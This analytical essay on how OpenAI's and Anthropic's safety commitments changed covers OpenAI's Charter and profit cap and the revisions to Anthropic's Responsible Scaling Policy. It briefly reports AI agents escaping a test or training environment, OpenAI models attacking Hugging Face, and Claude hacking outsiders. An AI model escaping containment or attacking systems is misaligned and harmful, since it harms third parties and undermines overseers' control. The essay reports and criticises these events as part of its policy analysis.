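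Katja Grace, who runs large surveys of AI researchers, challenged this way of thinking in December 2022, arguing that the community had dismissed slowing AI down without serious thought. She wrote that people had often held back technologies that looked valuable without needing a world government, and cited human cloning and the biologists' moratorium on recombinant DNA. She also questioned whether AI was an ordinary race. If the first superintelligence is likely to kill everyone, including its makers, a country gains nothing by building it first, and its rivals have reason to hold back too once they understand this.

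Alexander and Grace disagreed mostly about what was feasible. Alexander's example was a choice between OpenAI building superintelligence in 2040 and Facebook building it in 2044, but he admitted that a thirty-year delay would change the calculation. Which case was stronger depended on whether slowing the leaders would slow everyone or close rivals would keep going. Neither had much evidence, since hardly anyone in the community had tried to slow AI down. Their exchange shows that the habit of quiet persuasion was contested by the end of 2022, when the companies were still fairly small.

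### One community, spread across many employers

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024) examines how the community kept itself going. It analyses four of the community's activities: online forums and career advice, forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. It concludes that overlapping groups, including effective altruists and people who study threats to human survival, have merged into one "epistemic community" with shared values and ways of producing knowledge.

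In one account of the community, recruitment and research support each other. It gives the example of a hypothetical computer science student who joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, finds the forums and takes a job building language models. In her spare time she reads the community's papers on making those models safer. Companies, universities and policy organisations all employ people like her, so the community's ideas reach all three.

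Ahmed told Hendrix (2024), in *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power*, that the project began in 2022, when the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried was giving large sums to the field. Some computer science professors took grants from his foundation without looking into the ideas behind them. Bankman-Fried's exchange collapsed that November, but the community kept growing. Ahmed kept meeting people who said they didn't agree with all of effective altruism's ideas but really liked the community. People who stay for the community or the funding may not leave when the norms change.

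The study explains how ideas and people moved, but not how many members held a given norm or whether they later gave it up. It appeared in a journal issue about power and ideology in AI, most of whose contributors were critics of the industry. One of them, the philosopher Émile Torres, had spent ten years in these circles. Torres told Hendrix that the leading AI companies all grew out of the same set of movements, and that the profit motive is at most half the explanation for them. Alexander, who is far more sympathetic to those movements, gives a similar account of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, which makes Torres's account more credible.

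The community's closeness may also have weakened its research. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that by building its own institutions, the field avoided academia's problems but perhaps lost some of academia's strengths. One is independent checking. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot study of ten alignment papers, none of which cited an outside replication, audit or test of its main claim. Ten papers are too few to give a precise rate, and Navaie coded them alone, but such citations are unlikely to be common.

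### How many people work on AI safety, and for whom?

By September 2025 roughly 1,100 people worked full time on AI safety, up from about 400 in 2022. About 600 did technical research, and the rest worked on policy, advocacy and related areas. These numbers come from estimates of staff at more than a hundred organisations and are probably too low, because they leave out many university researchers and others who don't work for a recognised safety group.

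The same estimates put only about 110 of these people, a tenth of the total, at AI companies. This is almost certainly an undercount, since it includes just 25 people at OpenAI. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, counted about 373 safety staff at four companies, some 200 of them at OpenAI. Replacing the 110 with Olson's figure gives the best available estimate, which is that companies employ a little over a quarter of the field. Safety staff made up only 3.4% of the four companies' more than 11,000 employees.

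Many people now doing safety research have no visible tie to the early community. Safety papers rose from 0.3% of accepted papers at the three main machine learning conferences in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, based on a language model's classification of titles and abstracts. Five of the nine safety papers in 2019 had links to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 in 2026. Some of the other authors may share the early norms, but many probably never held them, so turnover alone could greatly change the field's typical view.

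## What happened to OpenAI's founding commitments?

OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, began in December 2015 as a non-profit research laboratory with close ties to the safety community. Its co-chairs were Sam Altman, who had warned that year that AI might end the world, and Elon Musk, who had just paid for a round of safety research. The founders announced their principles before they had a product or any investors, and OpenAI made further promises in 2018 and 2023. Several of these commitments were specific enough to compare with what OpenAI later did.

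Even the text of OpenAI's founding announcement has changed. In the copy that the Future of Life Institute posted the day it came out, *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), the founders want AI to be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) quotes the same words. On OpenAI's website, the sentence now ends "as possible", without "safely". It is unclear when or why the word disappeared. Deleting it on purpose would have been odd, because it supports OpenAI's later argument that it always meant openness to have limits.

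### From publishing research to releasing products

In its founding statement, OpenAI (2015) said it would strongly encourage researchers to publish "their work, whether as papers, blog posts, or code" and would share any patents with the world. In its April 2018 Charter, OpenAI still committed to providing public goods but expected safety and security concerns to "reduce our traditional publishing in the future".

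In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse, the first well-known case of the company holding back its work. It released the model in stages and finished that November. In March 2023 it launched the far more capable GPT-4 without disclosing its size, training data or methods, citing competition and safety. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and then chief scientist, told The Verge that the founders had simply been wrong about openness. If AI was going to be extremely powerful, he argued, it made no sense to give it away.

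In January 2016, before OpenAI had any customers, Sutskever told Musk and Altman in an email that it would make sense to become less open as they got closer to building AI. The email, which OpenAI published eight years later, is good evidence that money did not prompt this view. But it also suggests that some of the founders did not intend to be as open as OpenAI had publicly promised a few weeks earlier.

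Safety explains some of OpenAI's secrecy better than the rest. Publishing full instructions for building a powerful model could help criminals or careless developers, but withholding a model's size mostly hinders competitors, and OpenAI openly gave competition as a reason. It has also moved back toward openness in one respect. In August 2025 it released the weights of two smaller language models, its first such release since GPT-2. OpenAI had partly announced in advance its reason for no longer openly publishing its leading work, but competition probably led it to withhold more than safety required.

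OpenAI's other defence is that it found a better way to be open. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) calls the fear about GPT-2 "a misplaced worry" but credits it with leading OpenAI to *iterative deployment*, which means releasing successive models so that society can understand and adapt to each one. On this view, people learn more from using a model than from reading about it, and several small shocks are safer than one large one. This also reinterprets openness to mean that anyone may use the product, even though outsiders can no longer study how OpenAI made it.

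Iterative deployment works best for harms that appear gradually and can be undone. It offers much less protection against models that a company has not yet released. In July 2026, before the public had any chance to adapt to them, experimental OpenAI models broke out of a cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Why OpenAI dropped its cap on profits

The founders also promised to work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Their backers had committed $1 billion, and the founders expected to spend only a tiny fraction of it in the next few years. OpenAI later said that donations came to only about $130 million and that its leaders had concluded that advanced AI would require billions of dollars of computing power.

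In March 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money but limited their returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, or $1 billion on a $10 million investment. Anything above that would go to the non-profit.

OpenAI's strongest argument is that it needed capital. A year before it took investors' money, it wrote in its Charter that it expected to need substantial resources and "must be on the cutting edge of AI capabilities", because advocacy alone would not be enough. Donations would not have kept it at the cutting edge. But the argument depends on OpenAI having to be a leader itself. Helping others build safe AGI (artificial general intelligence, which the Charter defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work) would have cost less, and the Charter also counts that as fulfilling the mission.

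OpenAI at first defended its cap on investors' returns as a safety measure. *Planning for AGI and beyond* explains that the cap removed the incentive to "capture value without bound" and risk deploying something catastrophically dangerous. In October 2025 OpenAI abolished the cap and became a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose, whose investors hold ordinary shares. Altman had told employees that May that the cap made sense when a single company seemed likely to dominate AGI, but not when many were competing. His argument answers the worry that one firm's owners would collect most of the world's wealth, but not the worry about taking dangerous risks for profit, which competition makes worse.

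San Jose Inside's *OpenAI Cuts Sweetheart Deal with CA Attorney General* reports that the non-profit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26% of the company. This stake was worth roughly $130 billion. In exchange, the Foundation gave up its claim to everything above the cap, which would have been worth more than the stake only if OpenAI had become extraordinarily profitable.

OpenAI reinterpreted its promise about financial return in 2019 and dropped it in 2025. But it can still make its investors wait. Curry (2026) reports in *OpenAI's 2026 IPO Delay* that in September 2026 the company ruled out going public that year because of concerns about AI safety.

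### The mission on the tax forms

*The evolution of OpenAI's mission statement* (Willison, 2026) compares OpenAI's tax returns for 2016 to 2024 and finds six wordings of its mission. An American charity has to describe its mission in its tax return every year, and the tax authority can use the description to judge whether the charity still deserves its tax exemption.

| Tax year | What OpenAI wrote or changed |
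|---|---|
| 2016 | It aims to benefit "humanity as a whole", free of any need for financial return. It wants to help the world build safe AI and to share its plans openly. |
| 2018 | It drops the sentence about sharing its plans and capabilities. |
| 2020 | It drops "as a whole". |
| 2021 | It will "develop and responsibly deploy safe AI technology" itself, instead of helping the world to build it. |
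| 2022 | It adds "safely", so that its mission is to build AI that "safely benefits humanity". |
| 2024 | It deletes nearly everything and keeps one sentence, about ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity". |

OpenAI kept the phrase about financial return in its tax filings through 2023, four years after it began taking investors' money. The phrase was arguably still true of the non-profit itself, which had no shareholders, but it no longer described the enterprise as a whole.

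OpenAI's removal of "safely" from its mission statement attracted the most attention. Gioino (2026), in *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years*, links it to the restructuring. The timing fits, but "safely" had been in the mission for only two years, and the remaining sentence nearly matches the mission in the 2018 Charter. OpenAI did drop safety from its tax form, which had mentioned it in some way since 2016. This is weak evidence about its conduct, because nobody outside the tax authority was relying on the form to keep OpenAI careful.

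### A fifth of the computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI announced a team called Superalignment to find a way to control AI systems much smarter than people. OpenAI gave the team four years and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by the time of the announcement. Sutskever and Jan Leike, an alignment researcher, were to lead it.

The promise was less generous than it sounded, because it covered a fixed amount of computing power and OpenAI was growing fast. If the company had 100 units in July 2023 and 1,000 units two years later, the team's 20 units would have gone from a fifth of the total to a fiftieth. OpenAI didn't publish the amount or a schedule, so outsiders depended on employees to learn whether the team was getting its share.

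Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". At the time, OpenAI's exit agreements discouraged departing employees from criticising the company. Fortune reported that month, citing unnamed sources, that the team had never received anything close to 20%. OpenAI dissolved the team ten months after announcing it and moved the remaining members to other groups.

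OpenAI said it was integrating the work more deeply into its research, and some of what those groups did afterwards may well count as alignment. Without figures, outsiders can't tell whether it added up to the amount promised. OpenAI appears to have dropped the promise because other teams wanted the same chips. Dropping it because the problem had turned out to be easier than expected would have been a case of learning, but OpenAI did not argue that.

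*OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from late 2026, counts three more safety teams that OpenAI later dissolved, most recently the one whose job was to prepare for catastrophic risks. It treats these closures as a pattern, although a company can close a team and continue the team's work elsewhere.

### Could the non-profit overrule the company?

Until 2025 the non-profit's board had complete legal control of the company. It used this power against the chief executive once, on 17 November 2023, when it dismissed Altman, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire him and anyone who followed him. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and many of them also stood to gain from a planned share sale. Altman returned within five days. Three of the four directors who had voted to remove him left the board, including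 Sutskever, who by then supported his return.

Altman's dismissal was an imperfect test of whether the board could put safety before profit, because the board was not trying to stop a product. A law firm that reviewed the dismissal for OpenAI attributed it to a loss of trust, not to worries about safety or the pace of development. Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said that Altman had given the board inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. Employees might also have backed the board if it had been trying to stop a visibly dangerous model. But whatever its legal rights, the board plainly depended on people and computing power that it could not keep without Altman.

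Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* dates the start of the effort to restructure OpenAI to this crisis. The first plan, from December 2024, would have ended the non-profit's control. Not For Private Gain's *November update*, by a coalition of critics, says the plan would have made OpenAI an ordinary public benefit corporation alongside a separate charity with no explicit connection to AI safety.

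OpenAI needed the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based, not to oppose the plan, because they supervise charities and could have gone to court. Under pressure from both, it agreed in May 2025 to leave the non-profit in control. The main conditions they attached that October appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

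- The non-profit alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission and not the shareholders' financial interests.
- The non-profit's Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it. The committee's chair may not be a director of the company.
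- Within a year, at least two of the non-profit's directors must have no seat on the company's board.
- The non-profit must give California 21 days' notice before it agrees to change the company's mission or give up control, and senior staff must be available to meet the attorney general's office every quarter.
- The company must publish the Charter, according to California, and use its principles to carry out the mission, according to Delaware.

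These conditions turned several loose principles into commitments that an outside authority can enforce, but they have gaps. The non-profit controls the company through a special class of shares, which its board may choose to give up. The two boards are also still nearly the same. *OpenAI Report Card* notes that only two of the non-profit's eleven directors have no seat on the company's board, which is the minimum. It also says that the memorandum requires the Foundation to staff its safety committee properly. The memorandum doesn't say that, though it does oblige the company to supply staff and resources that the Foundation reasonably requests.

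In The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), the critic Weissman called the non-profit's control "illusory" because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the company. Paul Christiano, the second of the two independent directors, may test this claim. Christiano, whose method for training AI on human choices helped make ChatGPT possible, joined the board and its safety committee in September 2026. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level.

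California's attorney general also sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack, alleging unfair competition and a public nuisance. OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it had lost control of AI agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to the complaint as described in Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). Johnson (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents' summer hacking spree*, reports a further allegation that OpenAI answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted documents. No court has ruled on these claims. If they are true, the regular meetings did not give the state the information it needed.

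### The promise to step aside

OpenAI feared that a race in the last stage of building AGI would leave too little time for safety. Its most unusual commitment, made in its Charter, was therefore to "stop competing with and start assisting" any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to AGI before OpenAI did. OpenAI would settle the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

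Hardly any company has offered, as OpenAI did, to give up its business to a competitor. But OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to building AGI, and the words "before we do" leave a large loophole. If a careful rival had a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and OpenAI had a 55% chance, the rival would meet the suggested trigger, but OpenAI could reasonably say that it was just as close and carry on. The promise is therefore hardest to apply in a close race, when the temptation to rush is greatest.

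OpenAI has never announced that any project qualified. The obvious candidate is Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021 with safety as its stated purpose. The question has also become less hypothetical. Christiano notes that OpenAI has predicted that AI might be able to fully automate AI research within 18 months, and OpenAI can hardly rule out the same for its close rivals.

Altman's April 2026 statement of principles omits the Charter's promise to step aside. Euronews (2026) took this to mean that OpenAI would no longer do so. Formally, that goes too far, because the Charter, including the promise, was still on OpenAI's website in June, and the attorneys general had made it part of their conditions. Still, Altman commits OpenAI to being "transparent about when, how, and why our operating principles change" but does not explain the omission. The closest he comes is saying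 that he expects periods when OpenAI will need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further.

OpenAI's 2018 promise to join the leader in the AI race has never been tested, and the company no longer seems to plan around it. Changes in the industry could reasonably explain this. In 2018, OpenAI could imagine that joining the leader would end the race. With several companies now close together, helping one would leave the others racing, so the same concern for safety might call for a different remedy. However, OpenAI's own success did much to bring those competitors into the race.

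### Limits for everyone

On 30 November 2026 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed a different response to the race in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could loosen as safety methods and human abilities improved, but a company would have to show it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that surrendered humanity's control over its future, and that every leading AI company should be willing to make the same commitment.

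The proposal would measure progress by *perplexity*, a score for how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of 8 is roughly as unsure of the next word as if it were choosing among eight equally likely words, so lower scores are better. The first limit would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models do. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the proposal does not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it or what would happen if a company did not. *People must remain in control of the future* (Downes, 2026), a short commentary, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits.

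The Charter did not cover a race in which every competitor was careless or several were equally close, but the proposed shared limits would apply to all of them. OpenAI would also give up much less than under the Charter, which would have required it to surrender the lead and put its staff to work for a rival. With shared limits, it could keep its products and its place in the race, and its less cautious competitors would have to slow down too.

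OpenAI could keep the Charter's promise on its own, but the new limits require its competitors to agree. Altman and Brockman argue that without such an agreement, cautious companies would be left behind. This is a serious argument, and OpenAI has some standing to make it because it says it paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September 2026, after an agent escaped from a training environment, "at a real competitive cost". But the pause also shows that a company can sometimes slow down alone. Later that month, OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI* still listed building an automated AI researcher among the company's main goals.

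An agreement between competitors may also be illegal. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) describes a case in which four consumers accuse OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI of agreeing to slow AI down, in breach of American competition law. Their complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that coordinating on the pace of AI would require an exemption from competition law, and Altman had said that OpenAI would not wait for one.

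## What happened to Anthropic's promise to pause?

In 2021 a group of OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. They disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about how to develop AI safely, and chose to follow their own plan rather than argue over OpenAI's. Dario Amodei, who had led research at OpenAI, became chief executive, and several of the other founders had worked on GPT-2 and GPT-3.

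*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that the danger from AI depends on who builds it and how, so one careful company can make the whole industry safer. Such a company can publish safety methods for rivals to copy, show that precautions don't ruin a business, and argue for better laws. Amodei calls this strategy a *race to the top* and thinks it works partly through hiring. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then usually take more interest in it.

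Amodei acknowledges a conflict in this strategy. A company at the front can do more to raise its rivals' standards, but its presence there also speeds up the field.

### Did Anthropic promise to stay behind the frontier?

Many people in the safety community once believed, with some grounds, that Anthropic had settled this conflict by promising not to release the most capable models. In March 2023 Anthropic wrote that it did not wish to speed up progress in AI capabilities. It had trained the first Claude in spring 2022 but used it for safety research, and released it only after the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, and the writer Gwern Branwen both understood Amodei to have said that Anthropic would not meaningfully advance the frontier. The first two generations of Claude fitted that understanding because they were weaker than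 GPT-4. But in March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus, which beat GPT-4 on many standard tests.

Nobody has produced a public statement in which Anthropic promised to stay behind its competitors. In a pitch to investors that leaked in 2023, the company predicted that whoever trained the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up", which suggests it did not plan to come second. Amodei may have described an intention that his listeners heard as a promise. Anthropic probably benefited from the misunderstanding, which reassured recruits who did not want to help speed up a race.

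### A written rule for when to stop

The Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which Anthropic first published in September 2023, was a commitment in the strict sense because it consisted of if-then rules. If a model showed a certain dangerous ability, Anthropic had to have a matching set of safeguards, which it called an AI Safety Level (ASL). If the safeguards were not ready, it had to stop developing and deploying more capable models until they were.

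If tests show that a new model could give real help to someone making a biological weapon, the model needs ASL-3 safeguards. These include filters that block dangerous answers and enough security to stop ordinary criminals from stealing the model's weights. Anthropic described ASL-3 in detail but left the higher levels mostly undefined because it did not yet know what they would have to guard against.

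The policy had an exception from the start, and it widened over time, according to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research institute GovAI. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help prevent it. Under version 2, from October 2024, Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of the danger thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections, even if no catastrophe was approaching. Anthropic would then have to press the American government for regulation.

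Even so, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (May 2025) still described itself as "a public commitment" to hold back any model that could cause a catastrophe until adequate safeguards were in place. Few readers would have guessed from this that a competitor's carelessness could release Anthropic from the commitment.

The table sorts the main revisions by whether they reduced or increased the company's obligations. It is based mostly on the change log on Anthropic's website.

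| Version | Asked less of Anthropic | Asked more of Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 (October 2024) | A broader exception for careless competitors. Tests every six months instead of every three. | Closer tracking of whether it follows the policy. |
| 2.1 (March 2025) | No significant change. | A new threshold for models that could help a state's weapons programme. A review of the thresholds whenever safeguards move up a level. |
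| 2.2 (May 2025) | ASL-3 security no longer has to stop sophisticated insiders, or insiders working for a foreign state. | No significant change. |
| 3.0 (February 2026) | No promise to pause. The strictest security becomes a recommendation to the whole industry. | Regular risk reports, a public roadmap of safety goals, and an effort to match rivals' better safeguards. |
| 3.1 (April 2026) | The threshold for AI research refers to doubling the rate of AI progress, not just researchers' productivity. | No significant change. |
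| 3.2 (April 2026) | No significant change. | Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of its directors, may request outside reviews of the risk reports. |

Version 3.3, from May 2026, revised the threshold for new kinds of chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4 followed on 8 July and was still the newest on Anthropic's website in early December. Neither restored the promise to pause. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists the changes to the policy since the previous report. They concern the thresholds for AI research and new weapons, the dates that reports cover, redactions, and how reports are reviewed.

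Most of the rules Anthropic loosened were ones that could have delayed a model, while most of those it tightened required it to test, report or explain.

The May 2025 change is a small example of a company loosening a rule just before it had to meet it. Under the earlier text, the only insiders Anthropic was explicitly excused from stopping were "highly sophisticated" ones working for a state. The new text also excused it from stopping a skilled engineer with broad access who decided to steal the model weights while acting alone. Anthropic called the revision minor. Eight days later it launched Claude Opus 4, the first model it released under ASL-3. Anthropic recorded the change openly, and ASL-3 had mainly concerned attackers without state backing, but the timing suggests that the company adjusted the standard to fit the security it had.

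Anthropic deserves some credit by comparison for version 2.0, which it released with a list of its own lapses. Outsiders would have struggled to find most of them. Anthropic had finished one round of tests three days late, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities, and failed to design one set of tests with the safety margin that the policy required. It judged that none of these lapses had put anyone at much risk.

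### What Anthropic took out in 2026

Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, was a complete rewrite that divided the old commitments in two. Anthropic promises to do some things whatever its rivals do, chiefly to keep its ASL-3 protections. The more demanding measures, including security strong enough to stop most governments' hackers from stealing a model's weights, are now industry-wide recommendations, which Anthropic says it will strive to advance.

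Williams and Freund point out that this reverses Anthropic's default. The company used to start with strict safeguards that it could lower if competitors had weaker ones. It now starts with weaker safeguards and will strengthen them if competitors do, or if it has a clear lead.

Anthropic also raised the threshold for AI that does AI research. Under the old policy, if a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, the company had to publish an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new threshold is a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one year, which is roughly how Anthropic had defined the next threshold up. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic had announced that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the lower threshold but that it was becoming harder to be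 confident of this. Anthropic therefore removed the lower threshold just as its models were getting close to it. However, it had also published a report on 10 February on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its work, which included some of what an affirmative case would have covered.

Two new documents replace the promise to pause. One is a risk report, which Anthropic must publish every three to six months to explain how dangerous its models are overall and why it went ahead with them. The report also covers models that Anthropic uses only internally, if they add significantly to the risk. Outside experts have to review a report only if the model is extremely capable and Anthropic has removed a lot of the text, though the trust can now ask for a review in other cases.

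The other document is a roadmap of safety goals. Anthropic describes these as public targets, not hard commitments, and grades its own progress. It has met several of them. By April it had launched research projects on unconventional ways to protect its models from theft, an easy goal because it only required starting the work. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, Anthropic's archive of former goals, records a harder one. The company wanted an internal method for getting past its own bioweapon filters that worked at least as well as the combined efforts of everyone in its bug bounty, and it built one three months early. So far Anthropic has taken some of its non-binding goals seriously, but the goals don't specify when it should pause development.

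### Would pausing alone make the world less safe?

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite when it announced version 3.0:

- The thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models now pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, which makes it hard to argue that they are safe. But passing doesn't prove that they are dangerous, and slower laboratory studies finish only after more powerful models have come out.
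- Governments had done less than it had hoped, and American politics had turned against regulation.
- No company could meet the highest standards alone. The research organisation RAND had concluded that security against the most capable governments was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies.

Behind these reasons lies a more general argument, that one company makes the world more dangerous if it pauses while others continue. It depends on four premises:

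1. If Anthropic paused, its main rivals would not.
2. A pause would cost Anthropic its place near the frontier, and with it much of its ability to do safety research and influence others.
3. The rivals are less careful, so the danger is greater if they lead.
4. Pausing would not do enough good in other ways to make up for this.

Suppose only two companies, Careful and Hasty, are close to building a very powerful AI. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if Careful gets there first and 30% if Hasty does. If both race and each is equally likely to win, the chance is 22.5%. If Careful pauses alone, Hasty wins and the chance rises to 30%. If both wait until they have better safeguards, it falls to 5%. Careful should therefore prefer a joint pause to racing, and racing to pausing alone.

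Williams and Freund accept the first premise and think getting companies to act together is a real problem. The premise isn't always true, since OpenAI paused some of its own training in September 2026, but it did so because one of its agents had escaped, not because it was following anyone's example.

The second premise depends on how long the pause lasts. A few weeks would probably reduce Anthropic's influence only a little. But the old policy required Anthropic to wait until the safeguards existed, which could have taken years if nobody can yet build the strongest ones, and its case is most convincing for a pause that long.

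The third premise requires a company to judge whether it is more careful than its rivals, and every company has an interest in believing that it is. Anthropic has some evidence for this. Even *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a long critique of the company, considers Anthropic's models clearly better behaved than OpenAI's. But the numbers in the example also hold only if Careful's presence doesn't change how Hasty behaves. If competition instead makes both companies hurry and adds ten percentage points to the danger from each, racing carries a 32.5% chance of catastrophe, compared with 30% if Careful drops out. Amodei agrees that being ahead speeds up the field, so the dispute is over how much.

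Williams and Freund doubt the fourth premise most. A leading company that stopped because it thought its own technology was too dangerous would send a credible signal and might push governments to act. In the example, Careful's pause would be worthwhile if it had more than a 30% chance of leading a government to make Hasty wait too. Williams and Freund don't expect a risk report to have the same effect, even one that concludes the danger is unacceptable, because the company would be carrying on regardless.

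The argument also implies that Anthropic should work especially hard for laws that bind everyone. In early 2026, Williams and Freund thought its efforts fell short of what its own argument required. Nate Soares, who had announced MIRI's secrecy policy in 2018, made a similar complaint that November in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals*, writing under his online name (So8res, 2026). He is unsure whether it can be right to build a technology that threatens everyone on the grounds that one would build it more safely than others. But he is confident that anyone who does so must do everything possible to change the circumstances that seem to require it.

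### Was it a broken promise?

Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on version 3.0 of the policy, defended it in a personal post on the day it came out. Karnofsky had co-founded Open Philanthropy and was not at Anthropic when it wrote the original policy. He called the move away from implied promises to pause the biggest change in the new version. But he argued that Anthropic had always been free to revise the policy and had said it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. He conceded that people could easily have got the impression that Anthropic was binding itself.

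He also argued that the old policy created bad incentives. If admitting that a model had crossed a threshold meant stopping work, Anthropic had a reason not to admit it. Any rule that makes people report bad news about themselves has this problem, and the usual remedy is to have someone else do the measuring. Anthropic says there were no well-established organisations to do this. Williams and Freund reply that it could have helped to create them, for example by promising to work with them.

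Critics answered that a company hasn't really committed to anything if it can change the terms whenever they become burdensome. Several had said this years earlier, and some had thought it obvious that no company competing at the frontier would meet the security requirements for the higher levels. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz gives Anthropic credit for admitting in advance that it would not keep its promises. But he maintains that it still broke promises others had relied on, and that this will make it harder for AI companies and governments to trust one another in future agreements.

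Williams and Freund disliked the change at first but came to view it more favourably. They compare three options. Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, but they had never thought this likely. It could have kept the promise and then used the exception in it, which would have tempted it to play down how much danger its models added. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third option, mainly because they think honesty about a constraint is better than a promise nobody will keep. That is a good reason to be open about the change, but it doesn't excuse Anthropic for letting people believe in the promise for more than two years.

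Some of the change looks like learning. Anthropic could not have known in 2023 how ambiguous its tests would become, and RAND's conclusion about security came later. But ambiguity is a reason to write better thresholds, not to drop the consequence of crossing them. People in the safety community were already making the argument about rivals in 2022, and Anthropic made its promise anyway, when its models were nowhere near the thresholds. By 2026 its models were close, the company was far larger, and it might have lost its position by keeping the promise.

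If all four premises are true, Anthropic's original aim of reducing the overall danger justifies the new policy, and the company's mistake was making the promise in 2023. If the third or fourth is false, Anthropic drifted from its commitment under competitive pressure. The evidence doesn't establish which explanation is right, but the timing and direction of the revisions to demanding commitments suggest that drift explains at least part of the change.

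### Amodei answers his critics

In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, a lawyer who campaigns for AI regulation, publicly asked what kind of company Anthropic had become. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) sets out his nine criticisms and Amodei's full reply.

Four of the criticisms were about speed. Anthropic had a team designing its own chips, had made deals for $500 billion of computing power, was spending heavily on using AI to accelerate AI research, and reported that Claude now "leads" 26% of its AI development tasks. Two were about written policy. Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause, and the separate compliance framework it had written to satisfy new laws contained nothing binding about models used only inside the company.

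The last three were about how Anthropic dealt with government and the public. It had told Congress that incidents in which Claude hacked outsiders were best understood as a misconfiguration, a claim it later withdrew. It had also said that "you can't do safety from second place", and had given congressional offices a draft bill that would have overridden many state AI laws. Anthony Cimino, its head of federal affairs, said the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted, partly because Amodei's ideas for slowing AI down were too new to put into law. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, took the draft as a sign that Anthropic would accept a very poor compromise.

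Amodei agreed that the company could have handled the last three matters better. He called the first four ordinary business that had begun before he publicly proposed slowing down, and defended the policy changes as necessary for flexibility. He then listed choices from the past year that had cost Anthropic money. The company had supported California's AI safety law when regulation was unpopular, put unusually strict biological filters on its models, delayed a powerful model called Mythos, refused to sell to companies based in China, and clashed with the Pentagon. He wrote that these choices far outweighed Calvin's list.

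These choices are good evidence that Anthropic's insiders will sometimes accept a loss, which drift alone would not explain. Mowshowitz thinks the choices were sincere but that in several cases Anthropic had little choice. Most of them also don't address Calvin's central worry, because a company can filter questions about viruses very strictly and still shorten the time before AI becomes hard to control. On Amodei's list, only the delay of Mythos clearly slowed anything down.

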